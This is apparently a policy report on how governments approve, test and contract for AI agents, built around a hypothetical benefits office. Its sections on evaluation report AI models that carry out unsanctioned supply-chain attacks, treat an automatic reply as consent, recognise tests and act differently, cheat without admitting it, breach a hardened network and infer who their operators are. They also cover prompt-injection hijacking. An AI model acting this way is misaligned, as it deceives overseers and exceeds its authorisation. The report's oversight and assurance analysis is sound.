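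NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. More than 14 months later, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only one further document. It was an outline for predictive AI, which doesn't act through tools. The October 2026 update to the page renamed the project to comply with the order on "super intelligence" but added no agent overlay.

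The broader Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cyber security framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. In January 2026 it was a preliminary draft, with a full public draft and a final version still to come, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). Participants in earlier sessions told NIST that organisations were under pressure to adopt AI quickly and that it was unclear who was responsible for the risk. A profile can help an agency set priorities, but an assessor needs more specific instructions to decide whether an AI agent passes.

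NIST also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By January the centre had completed 14 voluntary pre-release tests of American models. It found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack through injected text than leading US models. In a separate test, it found a series of flaws that could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI then fixed them. These results can help an official choose between models, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The tests don't show whether the benefits office has given its agent too much access.

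The Pentagon has gone further for software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires it to go through the same security tests as code written by people. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Projects must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, so that an investigator can trace a fault to a model update.

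Some of the duties apply beyond programming. Pentagon components must assess the risks of each AI-enabled capability, check its performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards. But Harper mentions no requirement for a shutdown procedure or for limits on an agent's tools. The instruction also bars staff from putting non-public code into AI services the department hasn't approved. That rule would forbid much of what a contractor allegedly did on NIPRNet.

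The measures differ in whether anyone has to follow them:

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 and the authorisation process | In force | Federal agencies |
| NIST's agent overlays | Proposed in August 2025 | Nobody |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft in January 2026 | Nobody; voluntary guidance |
| NIST's work on agent security and identity | Information-gathering, principles and voluntary practices | Nobody |
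| Pentagon instruction on software | In force since September 2026 | Pentagon components |

Agencies won't have to use the overlays just because NIST finishes them. Civilian agencies must use SP 800-53 because a separate federal standard and White House policy require it. An agency could adopt an agent overlay as its own rule, or the White House could direct all agencies to adopt one.

### The GAO review of Pentagon AI

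Security approval is only one part of overseeing an AI project. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reviews another part, the Pentagon's policy on "Responsible AI". The policy consists of six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. The tenets cover subjects such as oversight, verification and monitoring. They apply to AI projects in general, and the projects in the review ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI.

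GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one project each. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, describes the respondents as ten officials involved in building the projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and three didn't know.

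EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the first result more strongly, reporting that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. Neither wording shows that the four systems were unsafe. A requirement may keep a system safe without mentioning the tenets, and the GAO official who led the review said some projects were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring may only mean that nobody had decided yet. But monitoring is cheaper to build in than to add later, so a project team should decide early.

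Six officials said their teams had found risks in operational use, which is mildly reassuring because a careful team would expect to find some. The four teams that had found none may have had harmless or unfinished projects, or may not have looked hard enough.

The sample can't show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true total was higher, so GAO examined fewer than 3% of them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the department's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed. Outsiders have few other figures because the Pentagon is exempt from compiling the public lists of AI uses required of other agencies, as GAO noted in a study of generative AI.

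GAO's staffing findings don't depend on the sample. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished in April. The council that brings the components together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

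Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, reports two survey responses that bear directly on agents. The Marine Corps said it had no access to the Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force said it couldn't learn enough about the data or algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models. An assessor who can't inspect a model has more reason to rely on limits outside it.

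The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly in military AI carries more risk than "imperfect alignment". That could be true of a defensive cyber tool needed during an attack. It is a weaker reason to leave seven oversight posts empty, because GAO argues that more staff would help the department adopt AI faster.

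### Approvals in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies less on a single approval. In 2023, the Ministry of Defence began replacing formal accreditation, which resembled the US process, with an approach called Secure by Design. Projects must now manage security continuously, and each project's senior responsible owner remains accountable for the risk. Civil departments follow a similar approach. Under the GovAssure scheme, independent reviewers also check the government's most important systems against a common framework.

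Continuing responsibility suits an agent better than an approval based on its state on a single day. But the responsible owner also wants the project to succeed, and there may be no fixed point at which someone else must approve the agent.

The AI rules mostly add scrutiny rather than requiring approval. Central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. In defence, the directive JSP 936 sets requirements for dependable AI, and an ethics panel set up in 2021 provides advice and challenge, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). Because the panel only advises, it can't stop a project, though it can embarrass one. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, can order a department to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Such an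 order would halt an AI agent that handles benefits, though usually after someone had complained.

### Approvals in Australia

Australia's Information Security Manual sets out steps similar to the American ones, from defining the system to monitoring it, and also requires an authorisation to operate. For systems classified up to secret, an agency's chief information security officer or a delegate decides whether to grant it. For top secret systems, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate decides, so an agency that wants to put an agent on a top secret network needs approval from outside the agency.

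A separate policy from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) covers civilian uses of AI. The version in force since December 2025 requires agencies to name an accountable owner for each significant use, assess its likely effects and keep a register, which they share with the DTA. Central officials can then see which agencies use similar tools and warn them all if one has a flaw. But listing an agent on the register doesn't approve it, and the agency assesses the risk itself. The policy excludes defence and the intelligence agencies, where a mistake could be most damaging.

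New South Wales has required its agencies to use a state AI assessment framework since 2022. Project teams answer questions about harm, fairness, privacy and accountability, and teams that give certain answers must pause until they have taken legal or other expert advice. Higher-risk projects can go to an expert review body. These checks can stop a project before a security assessment would normally find a problem, but they depend on teams answering candidly about their own work.

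Security approval can't be the only check on an agent, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The federal scheme used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients, and those calculations produced unlawful debts. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a case of automation causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The calculations would have produced the same debts on a secure server, so someone also needs the power to refuse an agent because its task is unlawful or its decisions are wrong.

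### The power to refuse

In the United States, the authorising official can refuse a system or withdraw its approval. A White House memorandum from April 2025 also requires civilian agencies to discontinue any high-impact AI use that doesn't meet minimum practices such as testing and monitoring, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Neither the GAO nor NIST can halt an agent. According to the official who led the GAO's Pentagon review, the Responsible AI tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction, so a project that ignores them doesn't automatically lose its permission to operate.

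Most of the people who can refuse to approve an agent work for the organisation that wants it. They know the organisation's work and can act quickly, but they are also under pressure to clear the backlogs the agent is meant to reduce. Australia's rule for top secret systems avoids this conflict by giving the decision to someone outside the organisation. A central office would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every agent, so governments could require outside approval only for agents that can reach classified records, stop someone's income or operate machinery.

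Officials can most easily refuse an agent before their office depends on it. Later, if nobody is left to do the work by hand, an official may extend a temporary approval that they would not have granted at the start. An approval should therefore require a working manual fallback. It should also name the errors or changes that automatically suspend the agent, so that running it again requires a new decision.

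## Evidence needed before an agent is given access

An official who can refuse an agent also needs grounds for accepting one. Vendors usually offer test results, which can show that an agent rarely fails at a particular kind of task. But it takes a great many tests to establish a very low failure rate, and the result holds only while conditions stay the same.

### What a clean test result proves

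Suppose the benefits office gives its agent 300 test letters and every reply is correct. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%, which means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would show no failures.

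| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 5,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a department whose agents handle 5,000 tasks a day would have a 99% chance of at least one failure each day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). That may be tolerable if the failure is a misspelt name, but if an agent could disclose someone's address to a violent former partner, the department might want a bound of 1 in 10,000 or lower. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which one person would need 1,000 hours to check at two minutes each. If one trial failed, the department would need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same bound.

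The trials also have to be independent and resemble the letters the agent will handle. Three hundred letters made by changing the names in ten templates are closer to ten trials than to three hundred. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that small changes in wording can alter a model's output. They consider success over repeated trials harder to characterise than success under given conditions, and more important in many settings.

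### When the bound stops applying

A hidden instruction that works in one wording out of a million might never turn up among 30,000 ordinary letters, but an attacker who finds that wording can send it every day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in ChatGPT's agent mode that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When its testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

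For deliberate attacks, the effort skilled testers need to bypass a system's safeguards is more informative than a failure rate. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. But the time its testers took to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

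A new version of the model also resets the count of clean trials to zero.

The bound also fails, though less obviously, if the agent behaves differently when tested. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may do this. More trials don't help, because each one measures the model's behaviour in tests, and hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had, despite countermeasures, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. Newer models may be harder still to test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

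### The September 2026 simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a simulation that shows how much a result can depend on the model and the test. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult cyber security challenges and counted how often they attacked external software projects without being told to. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, tested on fewer scenarios, completed none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against this activity, and the models could not reach any real system.

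An office that had tested its agent with GPT-5.5 would have learned little about the same agent running on Astra. But the 29.2% doesn't show how often an office agent would attack anyone, because the tasks were hacking challenges and AISI wrote scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour. Souly and colleagues also think that Astra may have attacked more often because it sometimes recognised the simulation, whereas in other tests, models that recognise an evaluation behave better. The attack rate in a test is therefore not a reliable maximum or minimum for the rate in real use.

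Clearer instructions helped. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The sentence is easy to add, but it is not an enforceable limit, since it failed to prevent an attack in 8% of runs.

An approval step needs a person or system that can refuse. In the original version of those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as consent in 44% of runs.

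OpenAI's own figures show Astra behaving better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra behaved worse than Sol in the other test, but both results can be right because the tasks differed. Neither test covered benefits letters.

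Evidence about an agent's conduct should come from tests, because what it says when asked can differ from what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the most serious episode from AISI's July incident in a simulation. Six of the seven models compared often continued an attack that they said, when asked directly, would harm real people. How much their answers and actions differed depended partly on the wording of the question. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers think it may partly have recognised that they were testing its conduct. In separate work on cheating, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

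The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners had already warned in May that results from such tests can change with minor differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. In their view, these weaknesses make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

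"Nearly impossible" is best read as meaning that behaviour tests can't justify access without other evidence. Taken literally, it would rule out approving any agent, but the agencies also recommend testing agents repeatedly, with different tools and levels of autonomy.

### A safety case for the benefits agent

A safety case combines test results with other evidence for one stated use, so the office can't simply claim that its agent is safe. It could claim that the agent can read letters about rent and draft replies without exposing one claimant's information to another or changing a payment that no clerk has checked. The office would then divide this into narrower claims:

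| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees only the file that matches the letter | The database refuses every other file, whatever the model requests | Database settings; refused attempts using the agent's own credentials | A search screen shows the agent other claimants' details |
| Nothing leaves the office without a clerk's approval | The agent has no right to send and no other route out | Checks of isolation | Test data reach an outside server |
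| No payment changes without a clerk's approval | The payment system requires the clerk's own login | Refused attempts to change a payment | The agent can use a session that a clerk has left open |
| Few wrong letters reach claimants | The agent makes few errors and clerks catch most of them | 3,000 past letters with known answers; drafts with planted errors | Errors exceed the agreed limit, or clerks approve too many planted errors |

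The first three claims depend on enforceable limits, while the fourth depends on how the agent and the clerks behave. If 1% of the agent's drafts are wrong and clerks catch 90% of those, one letter in 1,000 goes out wrong. This assumes that clerks catch real errors as often as planted ones. Real errors are often plausible figures, so the planted ones should be too.

Before testing starts, the office should write down which findings would defeat the case for giving the agent access. Otherwise, a project team with a backlog to clear can explain away an awkward result or quietly raise the limit. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) similarly recommends that US agencies define the results they expect in advance and compare the test results with them. Someone outside the team should also try to defeat the case, since the people who wrote it may again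 miss ways it could fail.

Developers sometimes act on findings that undermine a safety claim. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

### Enforced limits and good behaviour as evidence

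Evidence that a limit is enforced can be stronger than evidence that an agent behaves well. The office would need thousands of trials to show that the agent rarely asks for the wrong file, but it can show that the database blocks such requests by inspecting one rule and trying each route to the files. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether the agent recognises a test.

Apollo Research makes the related argument that failing to find dangerous behaviour doesn't prove it is absent, so agencies should also test whether their controls would contain a model that misbehaved. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra resists prompt injection much better than Sol and is less likely to take destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. These results are good reasons to prefer Astra for the benefits agent, since a better-behaved model tries to exceed its limits less often, but they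 don't justify removing the limits.

Limits can't show that the amount in a permitted reply is correct, so evidence for that part of the case has to come from the agent's results.

The limits may also be weaker than their designers believe. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test on a hardened simulated company network. AISI had built the network with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

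AISI had told the models to break in and had disabled their safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and some standard Windows protections were off. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test therefore doesn't show that an office agent would defeat a well-run network. But specialists who were trying to build a secure system missed the router mistake, and a benefits office is likely to make more mistakes than they did.

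A simple database rule will probably hold up better than a whole network, because there are fewer ways to attack it. But how well any limit has been tested depends partly on who has tried to break it. When a much more capable model comes out, the office should have it attack a copy of the system before using that model in the agent.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

A safety case covers only the dangers that its authors thought of. To find others, the Five Eyes agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. It looks for harm that arises from the way parts of a system interact, even when no part is faulty. Analysts work in four steps:

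1. They name the losses to prevent, such as a claimant losing income.
2. They draw who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back.
3. For each action, they ask how it could cause a loss.
4. They work out how that could come about and set a constraint to prevent it.

In the benefits office, the manager sets the rules, clerks approve drafts, the agent proposes changes and the database holds the figures that determine payments. Suppose the office now wants to let the agent update the recorded rent itself. Step three asks about four kinds of unsafe action:

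- The agent doesn't make a change it should make, and a claimant whose rent has gone up is underpaid.
- The agent makes a change it shouldn't, because the letter is fraudulent or concerns a different tenancy.
- The agent makes the right change at the wrong time, such as just after the monthly payment run.
- An action lasts too long or ends too soon. The agent suspends a payment until a document arrives, for example, and never lifts the suspension.

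Step four can uncover a cause that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a claimant writes on Monday that her rent is now £900, and on Tuesday that she made a mistake and it is £800. Two copies of the agent handle one letter each. The copy with Tuesday's letter finishes first, and the other then replaces £800 with £900. A test of either copy alone would find nothing wrong, because both letters were genuine, each copy read its letter correctly, and both copies were properly authorised to open the file.

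The remedy is a constraint that makes the database reject any change based on a letter older than the last one applied. STPA-Sec, a security version of the method, then considers how an attacker could exploit the system. If the database relied on the date written on the letter, a fraudster could send one dated next year and block every genuine update until then. The database should therefore use the date the office received the letter.

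STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and its results depend on who takes part. A clerk who has handled two contradictory letters in one week may be more useful than another software engineer. The office also has to repeat the analysis whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool changes the diagram from step two.

### Keeping the evidence current

An agent can get worse without anyone editing it when the model, the data sources or another system's format changes. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that non-engineers built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Once it was handling sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer.

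Their remedy is continuous assurance, a recurring check that the agent is still fit to use. The organisation lists everything the agent depends on and writes a "readiness contract" of minimum conditions. It then tests those conditions on a schedule and after every relevant change, and sends any failure to a named owner. The benefits office's contract might require that:

- the agent is using the current edition of the rule book
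- the database returns the expected fields and still refuses a forbidden file
- a fixed set of 50 letters still produces the right amounts
- the agent's owner still works there.

If a condition fails, clerks take over until someone fixes it. If nobody can inspect a condition, such as a setting inside a vendor's service, Levy and Berger would record it as unknown instead of assuming it passes.

These checks detect breakdowns, but they don't establish how often the replies are right. The clerks' reviews can measure that with little extra work. An office that handles 1,000 letters a day would have 30,000 checked drafts after 30 working days, enough to support the bound of 1 in 10,000 if none contained a serious error. The model would have to stay the same throughout, and a second person would have to recheck a sample, because a draft that a clerk approved without really checking it doesn't count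 as a trial.

The office also needs to know that the agent now running is the one it tested. Attestation can establish this for software. As the software loads, a security chip in the server calculates a hash of it, the same kind of short code that protects log entries, and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The database compares the signed hash with that of the approved version and refuses access if they differ. The hash should cover the agent's standing instructions and list of tools as well as its program code.

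An agent would still pass attestation if a hidden instruction had hijacked it or if it had a flaw from the start. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the office's own chip can't measure it. The vendor would have to provide an attestation that identifies the model version. Otherwise, the office would have to trust the vendor's claim about which version answered.

### What software can enforce and what people must judge

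Some requirements in the safety case are precise enough for software to enforce on every action. Others need a person to review a single case or many cases together.

| Requirement | When the office can apply it |
|---|---|
| Open only the file that matches the letter | At run time, in the database |
| Make no more than ten changes a minute | At run time, in the database |
| Run only the approved version | At run time, through attestation |
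| State the correct amount | Mostly at run time, if separate software recalculates it |
| Explain the decision accurately and clearly | In a clerk's review of the draft |
| Treat similar claimants alike | In a later review of many cases |
| Do only what the law allows | In legal review before approval, and again when the law changes |

Recalculating the amount is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the model, but it will repeat any error in the rent the agent entered. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at programming partly because a computer can check the result, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A benefits letter involves both kinds of work because it includes a calculation and an explanation of someone's rights.

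The office can gather this evidence because it controls the agent and the systems around it. If landlords started using agents to confirm rents, the benefits agent would exchange messages with software that the office can't inspect, test or stop. Reid and colleagues explain that the controls then depend increasingly on shared rules and other organisations. The office could still treat every message from a landlord's agent like an unverified letter.

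### What has been tried in practice

Few of these methods have a track record with agents in public offices. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways for decades. AISI has published a safety case template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Both address what people might do with a model rather than what an office agent might do by itself.

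STPA also has a long history, notably in aviation, but the Five Eyes guidance gives no example of its use on an agent. Attestation already works for ordinary servers. Levy and Berger tested a prototype of their framework on six scenarios, and its findings matched the expected ones in all six. They had written both the scenarios and the expected findings, so the test shows that the idea is workable but not how many real faults the framework would catch. The prototype also runs on a language model, which can deteriorate in the same ways as the agents it checks.

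Simulations like AISI's have been used most on current models, and such results have influenced at least one release decision. But these simulations test a model for general use. An office still has to test its own combination of model, tools and access rights, and it has no proven method to copy.

### Whether these demands are too high

A benefits manager could object that offices hire clerks without putting them through 30,000 trials, even though clerks also make mistakes, and that claimants suffer while the office studies the agent. A small office can't afford a team of safety analysts. If every agent needed a full safety case, staff might turn to unapproved tools with no safeguards.

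The comparison with clerks is fair for ordinary errors. The office should give clerks and the agent the same test letters, and if the clerks get 2% of the amounts wrong, rejecting an agent that gets 1% wrong would be unreasonable. But clerks tend to make different mistakes, while an agent that misreads a new rule may misapply it in every letter until someone notices. The office should therefore also compare how many people one error could affect.

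The evidence required can also increase with the consequences. Levy and Berger propose light checks for informal tools and stricter ones for agents in legal or financial work. The Five Eyes agencies recommend widening an agent's access in phases and reducing it again after failures. For an agent that only sorts post into folders, 300 trials without a failure and a named owner might be enough. An agent that drafts replies would need the safety case above, and one that changes payments without a clerk would also need hazard analysis, testing by outside attackers and much tighter bounds.

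Scaling the evidence to the use doesn't fully answer the objection, because the uses that need the most evidence may also save the most work. Scaling also fails if the office rates an agent by its assigned task instead of what its access allows it to do. An agent that only sorts post but has a login that can change payments needs the same evidence as an agent that changes payments, unless the office removes the login.

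## Procurement and contract terms

The vendor holds some of the evidence for a safety case. The benefits office can test its own database rules, but only the vendor knows when the model last changed or whether the model has attacked someone else's systems. The office can insist on that information only if a law or its contract gives it the right, and few laws do. A contract can also require safeguards before the law does. A European water company can demand a safe way to halt an agent today, although the AI Act won't require one until December 2027.

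The office has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still choose another vendor or keep its clerks on the work. A year later, the clerks have moved to other jobs, the case notes are in the vendor's format, and the vendor can charge for anything the contract omitted. The office regains some of that power at renewal. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to add its terms to existing contracts before extending them.

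A contract clause can require the vendor to supply technical controls on an agent and to pay if they fail, but it can't itself restrict the agent. For example, a ban on emailing strangers needs a mail rule to block those emails.

### US purchasing rules

Two OMB memos from April 2025 set the general policy for how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). The White House (2025) presented them as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", so speed was as much an aim as protection. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists a preference for American AI, duties to manage risk, and protections for interoperability (the ability of different vendors' products to work together). Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) still cited M-25-22 as federal policy on 28 October 2026.

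The 2025 memo on "unbiased AI", M-26-04, is stricter about enforcement, but its purpose is different: it requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that agencies should make compliance a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a fault. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued templates for these terms on 20 October. An agency could use the same wording to tie payment to a shutdown test, whose result is much easier to judge than the neutrality of an answer.

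The General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, has written a clause that covers agents explicitly. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies to purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which departs from the normal regulation and takes effect before formal rulemaking.

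GSA dropped or loosened several of the terms it first proposed. Its March draft would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA had removed that licence by June. GSA also dropped a ban on foreign components and replaced detailed neutrality rules with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

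Reactions focused on neutrality and data rather than on what an agent may do. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes a procurement scholar who called the neutrality requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", and an industry group that still fears the clause could keep technology companies out of government work.

### Model terms in the UK, Australia and the EU

Other governments mostly offer wording that buyers may adopt. The UK Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Procurement* (2025) suggests questions about how a supplier uses AI. The answers help a buyer choose, but they bind the supplier only if the buyer writes them into the contract.

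Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes *AI Model Clauses* (2025), with separate wording for suppliers who use AI to deliver a service and for agencies that buy an AI system. The distinction is useful because a consultant's coding agent can access government files even if the government never bought one.

The *EU Model Contractual AI Clauses* (2025) come in a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter version for other AI systems. They turn many of the AI Act's duties, such as logging and human oversight, into promises to the buyer. They leave liability, payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract, so a city that attached them to a contract with weak terms on these points would still lack a remedy.

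| Rule or model terms | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | In force since April 2025 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 unless OMB extends it | US federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| GSA clause | In force since October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow | Contractors in the GSA purchases it covers |
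| UK notice | Guidance issued in February 2025 | Nobody; it advises central government buyers |
| Australian model clauses | Second version, 2025 | Nobody, unless a contract includes them |
| EU model clauses | Updated in March 2025 | Nobody, unless a contract includes them |

### Terms for an agent contract

The office needs the right to have an inspector it chooses check the agent's isolation. In Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)*, Alan Shark of the Public Technology Institute advises state and local governments to demand independent verification, because the developers in this summer's incidents wrongly believed their tests were isolated. The contract must allow the inspector to try to break out of that isolation, since probing a vendor's cloud without permission may be unlawful.

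Prompt notice of an incident gives the office time to revoke access before more harm occurs. The GSA clause requires notice within 72 hours of discovery and daily updates after that. A fixed deadline stops a vendor from waiting for more facts, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its delay over the Medicare portal. But the clause covers only incidents that affect a model used in the contract and may affect government data. For most agencies, it probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, although anyone about to adopt a related model would want to know about it. The office should ask for notice of any serious incident involving the same family of models. The deadline should run from when any subcontractor first learns of the incident, because a model's provider may know before the contractor does, as Legal 500 points out. Compliance is hard to verify because the office can't count unreported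 incidents, but it can rehearse a notification and later compare dates in the vendor's records.

Logs let the office investigate without relying on the vendor's account. The GSA clause requires the vendor to make available a summary of the agent's recorded steps and an audit trail. The government owns the model's input and output data, but the final definition of output excludes metadata and logs, according to Mondaq. An agency that wants to own its agent's logs therefore has to add a term that says so. To check whether the logs are complete, the office can have the agent make 100 known requests, including some that the database should refuse, and count the log entries.

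The GSA clause also requires 30 calendar days' notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model. The notice lets the office know when its existing evidence will stop applying, but the office still needs evidence for the new version. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so an office with 1,000 letters a day could check about 21,000 drafts from the new version if it ran both versions side by side and clerks checked the extra drafts. If it found no errors, it could claim a serious error rate below about 1 in 7,000, but it might want a rate below 1 in 10,000. The contract should let the office keep the old version until the new one passes. If the developer withdraws the old version first, clerks will have to take over. The office can check which version is running if each log entry records it, ideally with an attestation from the vendor.

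Audit rights let the office check claims it can't test itself, such as the history of model changes. The contract should specify which records and staff the auditor can access, because a vendor may read a general right to "audit" as covering only its invoices. The office can test the right by asking for one record each quarter and timing the reply. Certificates alone provide weaker assurance than audit rights. The GSA clause lets contractors support their checks on subcontractors with written assurances, which an auditor should be able to compare with the underlying records.

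A shutdown right should let the office stop the agent without first proving a fault or paying a penalty. MeriTalk reports that the GSA clause requires only "commercially reasonable means" of human intervention. Lawyers could disagree about whether a two-hour wait for the vendor's help desk is reasonable. The contract can remove that doubt by setting a time limit for shutdown and requiring regular drills.

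Liability terms determine who pays for an agent's errors and give the vendor a reason to prevent them. Suppose the vendor charges £200,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If the agent misreads a new rule and overpays 5,000 claimants by £90 a month for six months, the loss is £2.7 million, and the cap covers about 7%. A higher cap will raise the price. A small vendor may still be unable to pay, so the office should ask for proof of insurance. Most respondents to the Market Connections survey had no liability or responsibility clauses for AI vendors. Even a good clause compensates only the office, so claimants need a separate way to get errors corrected.

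Exit terms keep the office from depending on a vendor it no longer trusts. The GSA clause requires the vendor to export government data in open or standard formats, then delete the data, backups and any model weights trained on it. The office can test the export by loading a sample into another system, but it can't fully verify deletion because no inspection can rule out another copy. It should secure its logs before the vendor deletes anything.

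### Draft requirements for the benefits office

The figures in this draft are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to fit the wording to local law.

| Draft requirement | How the office checks it | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment reaches only the destinations in Annex A. | An inspector tries other routes before launch and after each network change | Yes |
| The vendor reports an incident within 72 hours of the first discovery by itself or a subcontractor. | A rehearsal each year; a comparison of dates after a real incident | Partly, because an unreported incident may stay hidden |
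| Every requested action, including refused ones, reaches the office's log server within one minute. The office owns the log. | 100 known requests | Yes |
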